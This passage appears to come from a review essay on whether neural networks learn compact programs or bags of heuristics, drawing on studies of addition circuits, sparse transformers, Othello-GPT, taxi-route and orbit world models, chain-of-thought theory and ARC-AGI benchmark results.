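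The researchers checked the two paths by suppressing features in Claude. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. When they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91, although the same logic would give 92. Suppressing the digit-pair feature spread the answers over a range of about five, much as removing the last-digit rule did in the worked example. The two paths are therefore a good approximation of the model's computation, but they leave part of it out.

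When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The trace did not contain this procedure. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to describe sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while training on the answers produced the mechanism it uses to add. A model's description of its own method is therefore weak evidence about whether it runs a program.

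The digit-pair feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the model had to predict the year, 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model reuses this feature much as a program reuses a subroutine, although the feature consists of a memorised fact about two digits.

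### Different levels, with one real disagreement

The heuristic and trigonometric accounts of addition are largely compatible, because a neuron that reads from a helix can behave like a heuristic. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave that repeats every 100 and peaks when the sum is 95, and the neuron is active only when the wave is above 95% of its peak. For sums up to 100, the neuron follows a range rule: it is active from 90 to 100. A wave that repeats every 10 produces a last-digit rule in the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves like these to GPT-J's most important neurons, and the fitted versions achieved about 75% of the performance of the real ones.

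Anthropic's features partly fit this picture, since they include precise rules about last digits and rough rules about size. But some, such as one for numbers that start with 95, are hard to express as waves. The helix probably describes much of the information well, while the heuristics describe what neurons do with it.

The remaining disagreement is over whether the rules belong to a single method. The units in the modular addition networks were also unreliable individually, but one formula described most of them and explained why their errors cancelled. Nikankin and colleagues identified a list of rules but no such formula. If someone isolated the step that combines the two helices and derived the neurons' rules from it, that would show that the heuristics are parts of an algorithm. For now, the evidence fits a shared representation of numbers and a loose collection of rules for using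 it.

Researchers had not settled the matter by 2026. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a split between studies that find heuristics or pattern recognition and studies that find structured pathways for separate digits or positions. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports rotational structure in how Llama 3 represents digits, which further supports a geometric account of the representation. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) describes a frame for numbers that different operations share, but Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons important to each operation were unique to it. Both results could hold if the operations share a representation but have partly separate rules for reading it.

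These accounts cover only short numbers, so none of them describes a program in the strict sense. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100, and Nikankin and colleagues chose problems in which each number and the answer was a single token. A longer number takes up several tokens, so the model also has to line up the parts and carry between them. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, has a separate token for every digit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that it must need an additional method to combine them. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such models might give different results, because the schoolbook method depends on separating the digits. For now, the best-supported description of single-token addition is a circuit made largely of heuristics.

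### Could the mess be a program seen at the wrong level?

Furman's reply to untidy findings like these relies on a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording, who applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that ran early video games. They recorded its transistors' activity and removed transistors to see which games stopped working. These methods failed to explain how the chip worked, although it was certainly running programs. The same transistor might help keep the score, draw a character and play a sound, because a program is organised around instructions and stored values rather than transistors.

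Furman argues that neurons with several unrelated roles may likewise be part of a program that isn't organised neuron by neuron. He thinks the modular addition networks and InceptionV1 are unusual only in being readable, which he attributes to strong constraints that forced their programs into a simple form.

Furman is right that disorder at one level doesn't rule out order at another. But if a tidy algorithm supports the program view, and an untidy network is a program in an unfamiliar code, no result could count against that view. A collection of heuristics would also produce neurons with several roles, so finding such neurons doesn't favour either view. Furman accepts that studies of network internals can't yet settle the question, and he uses indirect evidence for the rest of his case.

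The analogy also depends on knowing that engineers designed the 6502 to run programs and that people wrote the games, and we have no comparable knowledge about language models. A working 6502 also gets every addition right, whereas GPT-J got about a fifth of the sums below 100 wrong. And Nikankin and colleagues found that most of the important neurons followed readable rules that predicted the effects of ablation. Anyone who thinks that neurons are the wrong level of analysis needs to explain why these rules work as well as they do.

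The helix is the best example so far of what Furman's argument needs, because nine values replace a much longer description. The example is convincing to the extent that changing those values changes the answer as predicted. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues set a similar standard in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They take understanding a network to mean being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal. They agree with Furman that networks don't divide naturally into neurons, attention heads or layers, but they treat any other division as a hypothesis that needs testing.

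By that standard, someone who believes that a language model has a program for addition should identify the program's variables in the model's activity and predict how changing one of them will change the answer. The program should also predict the model's errors better than a list of heuristics does, and predict what happens with numbers of other lengths. If researchers keep looking at different levels and find nothing that makes these predictions better than the heuristics, the program view becomes less likely.

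### Training a network to be readable

Furman's claim about constraints suggests another test, which is to train networks so that any compact mechanism is easier to see. If ordinary networks contain such mechanisms but their many connections obscure them, a network with very few connections should be able to do the same tasks with small circuits. If the tasks instead require many overlapping rules, the circuits should stay large or the network should perform worse.

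OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. For each of 20 simple tasks with two possible continuations, the paper then searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task when every other part of the network was fixed at its average activity. The sparse networks' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks equally good at predicting code. Removing the sparse networks' circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks.

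One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The whole circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit amounts to a short set of instructions for where to look and what to copy.

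Another circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. One open bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the circuit gets both cases right. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit will wrongly close the nested list with a single bracket.

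The OpenAI team predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete network. They also got the network to close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same kinds of mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method and that it isn't a product of sparse training.

These results support part of Furman's argument, since some behaviours that look tangled in ordinary networks do have a compact mechanism. But a compact mechanism isn't necessarily general. Unlike the bracket programs that Huang and colleagues extracted, the sparse network's circuit doesn't correct for the length of the text, so it is a readable heuristic that fails on long inputs. Making a network sparse can therefore reveal that its method was not a program in the strict sense.

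The test has so far covered only simple behaviour. The OpenAI team studied three circuits in detail, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. One of the three, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, was only partly readable. For more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes. Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, so the team doesn't expect the method to produce or fully explain the most capable models. The team says such models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

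The team also trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate activity between them. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The team describes this work as preliminary.

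A replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly confirmed that sparse networks have smaller circuits, but found that the search for small circuits can produce one the network doesn't use. One experiment used a nonsense task in which the "right" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of the cases right. The equivalent task with "he" and "she" needed about ten nodes.

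Another experiment in the replication used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The sentences used to find the circuits always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's sex or by picking the opposite of the second's. On new sentences with two names of the same sex, the full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the extracted circuits gave it almost no probability, so they must have been relying on the second name, which can't explain the full network's success. The replication replaced removed parts with zeros rather than averages, which its author thinks may have made the circuits less faithful.

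A small circuit is a hypothesis about the full network, so its predictions have to hold for that network on inputs not used to find the circuit. The bracket circuit passed such a test when the full network failed on long lists, as the circuit predicted. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests whether individual weights can be understood across all of the training data, not just on single tasks, since a component may do different jobs in different kinds of text. A comparable experiment for addition would train sparse networks on sums and check whether the separate rules for size and last digit remain or merge into one method that also works on longer numbers.

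## Board games, street maps and planetary orbits: do networks recover the rule behind the data?

Board games, taxi routes and planetary orbits are better test cases than addition in language models, because a short program generated the training data and researchers can check whether the network learned that program. Language models learn addition from text of every kind, which no single program generated.

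In all three cases the program keeps a state and applies an update rule to it. In a board game, the state is the position of the pieces, and the rule changes it after each move. On a taxi ride, the state is the current intersection and the destination, and each turn moves the taxi along a street. For a planet, the state is the masses, positions and velocities, and Newton's laws determine how it changes. The parity loop has the same form, with "odd so far" or "even so far" as its state.

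A network can encode a state without running the rule that updates it. Suppose a transformer computed the parity of the first five bits with one XOR tree, the parity of the first six with a separate tree, and so on. A researcher could read the parity so far from the network's activity at every position, even though the network would never have computed each parity from the previous one.

### Othello: a board built from local rules

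Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves. They represented each of the 60 playable squares with an arbitrary symbol and gave the network neither the rules nor a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they trained another copy with a quarter of the game tree missing. They had picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every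 game that began with it.

They then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some quantity from a network's internal activity. A probe with one hidden layer got 1.7% of squares wrong when reading the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

A probe may pick up information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also adjusted the network's activity until the probe's reading of one square changed. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce. This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses an encoded board to predict moves.

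Linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activity, got more than 20% of squares wrong when classifying discs by colour, and Li and colleagues concluded that the encoding was nonlinear. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up in which linear probes instead classified discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, and were more than 99% accurate from the fourth layer onwards. A disc's colour is the XOR of "mine" and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum can compute XOR. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network does not represent a state. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later reported that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the board layout when trained on Othello.

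*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on reverse-engineering the network, found that it builds this board using many rules that each cover a small part of it, rather than as a short program would. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This rule fails when the move to A4 trapped discs along a different line, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. The network's estimate for a square often swings back and forth from layer to layer, as such corrections would suggest.

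Similar detectors identify legal moves from the board. In three of the later layers, the team found neurons that detected, almost without error, 75% of the 1,036 disc arrangements that make a move legal. Singh and colleagues automated the search with decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. Replacing such neurons with their trees did little harm, even though removing them did a lot.

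The rules overlap, however. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern that made a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the cases that depended on that pattern, and in 8% of the cases where a different pattern made the same move legal. In the other 66% of cases that depended on the switched-off pattern, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability, which suggests that other mechanisms support the same prediction.

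The architecture partly explains why Othello-GPT has no compact update rule. The obvious program updates the board up to 60 times in a row, but the network has only eight layers. According to a comment on the interim report, the network also can't reuse the boards it has already computed. If the sixth layer finishes the board for move 20, the early layers can't use that board when they process move 21, because information only passes from earlier layers to later ones. The network has to work out each board afresh from the list of moves.

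Another commenter argues that a list of local rules might still be a parallel algorithm if a short description generates the whole list. One sentence in the rulebook does generate all 1,036 patterns, but nobody has shown that the weights also contain that short description. Othello-GPT has separate neurons for separate squares, so training had to find each copy of a rule individually, whereas InceptionV1 applies the same weights everywhere in an image. The interim report couldn't rule out a succinct algorithm alongside the heuristics, although its best guess was a bag of heuristics.

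### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network can also make legal moves while its model of the world is badly wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, which hold 1,000 discs each, until all are full. A model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

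Their main experiment used the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections. They used the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides to generate routes, written as lists of compass directions, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. One transformer learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. Between 96% and 99% of the routes the transformers generated for new trips were valid. For the first transformer, 97% were also the shortest possible.

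A linear probe could usually recover the current intersection from the network's activity. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network allowed the same continuations after two partial routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. It should, because the same directions are legal after both. They called this test compression. They also introduced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random.

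| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression (1 is perfect) | Valid with no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The training routes for shortest paths averaged about 40 symbols, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn puts at least one detour in roughly a third of routes. About a third failed, so a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail. A program with a map would plan again from the new intersection.

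Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their procedure kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could. The resulting map still contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes weren't just random.

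The results depend heavily on the training data. Efficient routes contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, whereas random walks consist mostly of wrong turns. A larger network didn't make up for this. The one trained on altered shortest paths had 1.5 billion weights but handled detours no better than the one trained on plain shortest paths, which had 89 million. Training data mattered in Othello too, where networks trained on random games passed the compression test and handled detours, but those trained on about 112,000 championship games failed both tests.

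Some of the tests can also give a low score to a network that has a consistent map. One checks whether the network allows every direction that is legal at one intersection but not at another. A network trained on shortest paths may learn to rule out legal turns that waste time, so its low score on this test doesn't show that it lacks a map. The compression and detour tests are fairer, because a network with a consistent map could pass them and still produce short routes.

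Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in large language models using seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified three-person puzzle. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, giving it a compression score of 0.21.

### From planetary paths to forces

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the law that explains them. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, using each planet's coordinates as the input. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

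To find out what the network had learned besides prediction, they introduced the inductive-bias probe. A few examples are compatible with many rules, so the way a network fills the gaps between them reveals which rules it prefers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a state that the network might have learned. For Newtonian mechanics, this is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
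2. Create many small datasets whose answers depend only on that state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples, each with a different linear function of the state.
3. Fine-tune (train further) a separate copy of the network on each dataset, and run every copy on new orbits.
4. Compare the answers for pairs of orbits. If the network relies on the state, orbits in similar states should get similar answers from each copy, whatever function that copy learned. An "oracle" that receives the true state shows how similar the answers should be.

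The network did poorly. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned the network on about 9,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of test systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When run on the oracle's predictions, the search found Newton's law every time.

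In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a list of 450 planetary positions with numbers for the force at ten of them, not labelled as forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor too. Newton's law was certainly in their training data, so failing this kind of test shows only that a model didn't apply the law, not that it lacks it.

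### Did the network fail, or the test?

The oracle in the force test was a nearest-neighbour rule, which predicted the force from the two training examples with the most similar states. It "recovered" Newton's law by pure interpolation, because it measured similarity in the right space. Like the network that counts 1s before copying the nearest answer for parity, it needed a good representation but no compact law. The force test can therefore detect whether a network represents the state, but not whether it uses a compact law.

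The comparison also favoured the oracle, which received the masses directly. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so no network could work out the size of the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by supplying the force at two points for every test system, but the network still had to learn to use them. They also repeated the experiment with two bodies of similar mass, and the formula was wrong again.

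A more serious objection is that fine-tuning changes the network being tested. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, replicated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe that left the network unchanged. Across 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy came from the network's representations. Symbolic regression on that probe's output found a 1/r² term and an extra term that isn't in Newton's law.

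They traced the damage to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. During fine-tuning, information about speed and distance from the star faded in the later layers, while information about mass survived. Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, the original network predicted badly and the linear probe found almost nothing, but a fine-tuned network still reached a correlation of 0.71 with the quantity of interest.

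Vafa and colleagues' own Othello results raise similar doubts about the inductive-bias probe, because it failed to detect something useful that a network had learned about the board. By the probe's measure, training a transformer on Othello made it no more likely to treat identical boards alike (0.70, compared with 0.71 for an untrained network). Yet the same training raised its accuracy on the new task of judging which player had more discs from 75% to 96%.

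They suggest that networks learn "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output whole boards, the boards often contained mistakes but implied the right set of legal moves. This is compatible with accurate probes, because a probe that gets 99% of squares right, with independent errors, will get all 64 right on only about half of boards.

### Kepler's answer and Newton's answer

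The encoding of the coordinates also made the task harder. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the published network and found that it had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds in its representation. In a simpler task with waves, widening the representation didn't help but using fewer symbols did, so a larger network might not have solved the problem.

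Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added to keep small errors from building up. These networks predicted orbits more accurately. The law they learned depended on how much of the past they could see:

| Positions visible | How well a linear probe reads the force (R²) | How well it reads the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
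| Last 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network that sees only a planet's last two positions needs the force to predict the next one, which is approximately twice the current position, minus the previous one, plus the acceleration times the square of the time step. For example, a planet might follow a circular orbit of radius 1, recorded every 0.2 units of time, with the strength of gravity set to 1. If its last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0), continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is on the circle.

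This is the clearest case in which a general-purpose transformer recovered the compact law, but Liu and colleagues made the law much easier to find. Every orbit in their dataset had the same sun, so the pull at a given place was always the same. In Vafa and colleagues' data the star's mass varied, and two positions wouldn't have been enough to work out that mass. Vafa and colleagues mention another success from 2023, when a network recovered Newton's law of gravity after researchers had built his laws of motion into its design.

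Internò and colleagues' correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, which is lower than the table shows for Liu and colleagues' networks that relied on ellipses. So being able to read the force that well doesn't show that a network predicts orbits by computing forces. A better test, suggested by Li and colleagues' Othello experiment, would be to change the encoded force and see whether the predicted path bends accordingly.

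Newton's law isn't obviously the best rule for predicting these orbits. The networks that saw 100 positions made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. Vafa and colleagues had also generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives the position along an ellipse at any time, and they left out the pull between planets. The shortest program for their data may therefore use Kepler's equation rather than Newton's law. Newton's law would help with problems outside the data, such as three bodies that attract one another, but the training didn't reward networks for being able to solve them.

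### Encoding a state without running its update rule

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) set one condition for capturing the state and another for capturing its update rule. First, the network's internal representation must determine the true state. Second, applying the network's own update to that representation must give the same result as letting the world take one step and encoding the new state. Probes test only the first condition. In a simulation of a cart that has to swing up and balance a pole, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider kept the encoding perfect and added noise to the update rule. Probes still read the state perfectly, but plans based on the faulty updates earned less reward.

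They then tested three systems designed to learn an explicit update rule, on simple tasks such as controlling a pendulum. Two of the systems, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards from camera images even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. When TD-MPC2 had to plan with its learned update rule alone, the versions trained on images did much worse on the pendulum and the cart. Other parts of the system, which had learned directly which actions earn high rewards, had been compensating for the bad predictions. Versions that received the true positions and velocities learned accurate updates and did as well with the update rule alone as they had with the full system.

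Othello-GPT mostly meets the first condition but could not have met the second, because it can't compute each board from the previous one. Liu and colleagues' two-position networks come closest to a program in the strict sense. When such a network generates an orbit, it applies the same step to its own output, and it can repeat this any number of times. The loop comes from how the network generates its output, so training only had to supply the step, much as in the recurrent network that learned parity.

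Training puts little pressure on ordinary transformers to form a compact state, because attention lets them look up any earlier part of the input. Vafa and colleagues' tests on a simple walk along five positions fit this explanation. Every network always predicted a legal move, but an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) scored 0.78 on a measure of whether it treated identical positions alike, while a transformer scored 0.48.

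Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add the missing pressure towards a consistent update rule during training. Alongside the transformer, they train a small network to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next symbol. They prove that if both networks learn their tasks perfectly, the internal state contains everything from the past that is needed to predict the future. They also report better results than ordinary training on tests of world modelling and planning. The extra network is needed only in training, so the finished transformer has the same design as before.

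## Reasoning models on puzzles and proofs

Chatbots generate text in the same kind of loop as the orbit networks. They produce one token per forward pass, add it to the text and run again. Since 2024, developers have trained them to use this loop to work on a problem before answering it. The resulting reasoning models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that they can read back and build on. Many current systems also write code, run it and read the output.

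The weights and the whole system may need different descriptions. The weights compute a function in a single pass, whereas the system may run millions of passes, as well as programs it has written, before it answers.

### What one pass can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it can perform no more sequential steps on 10,000 tokens than on 10. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC0. Circuits can solve these problems with a constant number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a certain number of their inputs are 1.

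TC0 is small, but it contains parity. For 8 bits, eight threshold gates can check whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to eight. The circuit inverts the outputs of the even-numbered gates and feeds all eight signals into a last gate, which outputs 1 if at least five of them are 1. For 10110010, which has four 1s, the first four gates output 1 and the others output 0. After the inversion, four of the eight signals are 1, so the last gate outputs 0, for "even". If the string had one more 1, five signals would be 1 and the last gate would output 1, for "odd". A hundred bits need 101 threshold gates but still only two layers, whereas the XOR tree would grow from three layers to seven.

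So the TC0 limit can't explain why the transformers that Huang and colleagues trained on parity failed on long strings. Numerical precision may be part of the reason, because flipping one bit changes an average over n positions by only 1/n. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that at constant precision, a model built only from gated attention can't compute parity without writing intermediate tokens.

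Problems where the order of events matters are harder. Suppose someone swaps five cups n times, two at a time, and we want to know where each cup ends up. A finite-state machine with 120 states, one for each arrangement, can track the swaps one by one. But this problem is among the hardest in a class called NC1, and if NC1 is larger than TC0, no fixed stack of layers can solve it for every n, whatever its weights. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is larger, but nobody had proved it by August 2026. The claim that one pass can't decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets depends on similar conjectures.

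### What chain of thought adds

With a chain of thought, a transformer can compute parity by writing the answer so far after each bit. For 10110010 it would write 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Each new token depends only on the last token written and the next bit of the input, so a lookup table with four entries can choose it. The weights could therefore contain a lookup table while the whole system runs the parity loop, a program in the strict sense. But the weights also have to find the next bit, and if they can do that only at positions that appeared in training, the loop will fail on longer strings.

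Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the number of tokens it may write before answering an input of length n:

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and they know of no concrete problem where it helps |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can, including the cups |
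| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary program can solve in a time that is a fixed power of n |

The proof makes the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step, including the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has only this log, not the tape itself, so to read the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up the moves to get the position, searches the log for the machine's last visit there, and retrieves the symbol written then.

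Attention computes averages rather than sums, so the same position, 3, appears as 3/6 after six steps and as 3/10 after ten. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore store 1/6 or 1/10 next to it. The pairs (3/6, 1/6) and (3/10, 1/10) are both multiples of (3, 1), and layer normalisation rescales them to the same values, so the search can match them. The bracket-matching program that Huang and colleagues extracted from trained weights corrected for length in much the same way, using the share of the start marker.

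These theorems show what some setting of the weights could do, but not whether training will find that setting. They also assume an idealised form of attention, a slightly modified layer normalisation and numerical precision that grows with the length of the text. The precision assumption may not matter much for the general conclusion, since *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a result in which chain of thought lets models with finite precision and a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems.

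### Two disputes about long calculations

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multi-digit multiplication and logic puzzles. GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and almost none with more digits. Its accuracy fell as the longest chain of dependent steps in a problem grew. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched pieces of a calculation to pieces seen in training instead of carrying out a general procedure. Asking the models to write out their steps did not fix this, so the finding applied to the whole system of the time, including its written steps, as well as to single passes through the network.

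Two years later, researchers at Apple made a similar case against reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. One of their tests was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but beyond a certain number of discs their accuracy fell to zero. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared that size, and giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

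Critics replied that the test measured the wrong thing. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n discs has 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs, and the models had to list every move within an output length limit. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 in 36% of attempts. When the critics asked instead for a program that prints the moves, the models could write one that works for any number of discs. Some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution.

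The critics were right that failing to carry out a long procedure by hand doesn't show that a system lacks the procedure. But their objections don't explain why models also went wrong within a few moves on a river-crossing puzzle that has an 11-move solution. The Apple team suggested that such puzzles were rare in the training data, which would account for the failure if the models depended on familiar examples.

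Neither result showed a lasting limit. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that people mocked models for being bad at multiplication a few years before one helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Systems can now also follow a plan through long games whose rules they have to work out themselves.

### Chollet's test for new problems

François Chollet, creator of the deep learning library Keras, has long argued that deep learning only interpolates and therefore fails on problems that are really new. He thinks solving those problems requires searching for a program that fits the few facts available, perhaps guided by a neural network.

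In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test this. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers to other puzzles doesn't help.

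For five years, results on ARC-AGI-1 fit Chollet's argument. A program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations won the first competition in 2020 with about 20%, while GPT-3 scored zero and GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, scored about 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computation. Chollet accepted that this was new, and suggested that o3 was searching for programs written in ordinary language, with each chain of thought as a candidate program. Language models that answered without test-time reasoning still did poorly on the benchmark in early 2026.

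The benchmark has since had two successors. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) has harder grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of games with no stated rules or goal, and it scores a system by how few actions it needs compared with people.

| Version | Early result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | Near the maximum for the best models |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (winner of the 2025 competition) | 91.25% (winner of the 2026 competition) |
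| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (best model at launch, March 2026) | 81.2% with the standard set-up, 100% with the developer's own |

The 2025 winner needed about $0.20 of computation per puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest scores for the two newer versions of ARC-AGI, from the results of 4 December 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard set-up, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with OpenAI's set-up.

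### Search, gradient descent and the software around the model

Many of the best systems search for programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Several copies of a language model write candidate programs and test them on the example grids, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, gave a 2025 award to SOAR, which trains a language model on records of its own searches so that it writes better programs.

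Search can even work without a neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a system with no neural component that looks for the programs that best compress each puzzle. It scored 13% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and 32% on the competition's leaderboard when combined with the neural system that won in 2025. Both scores are well below those of systems in which a strong language model proposes the programs, so the model seems to contribute much of the search's success.

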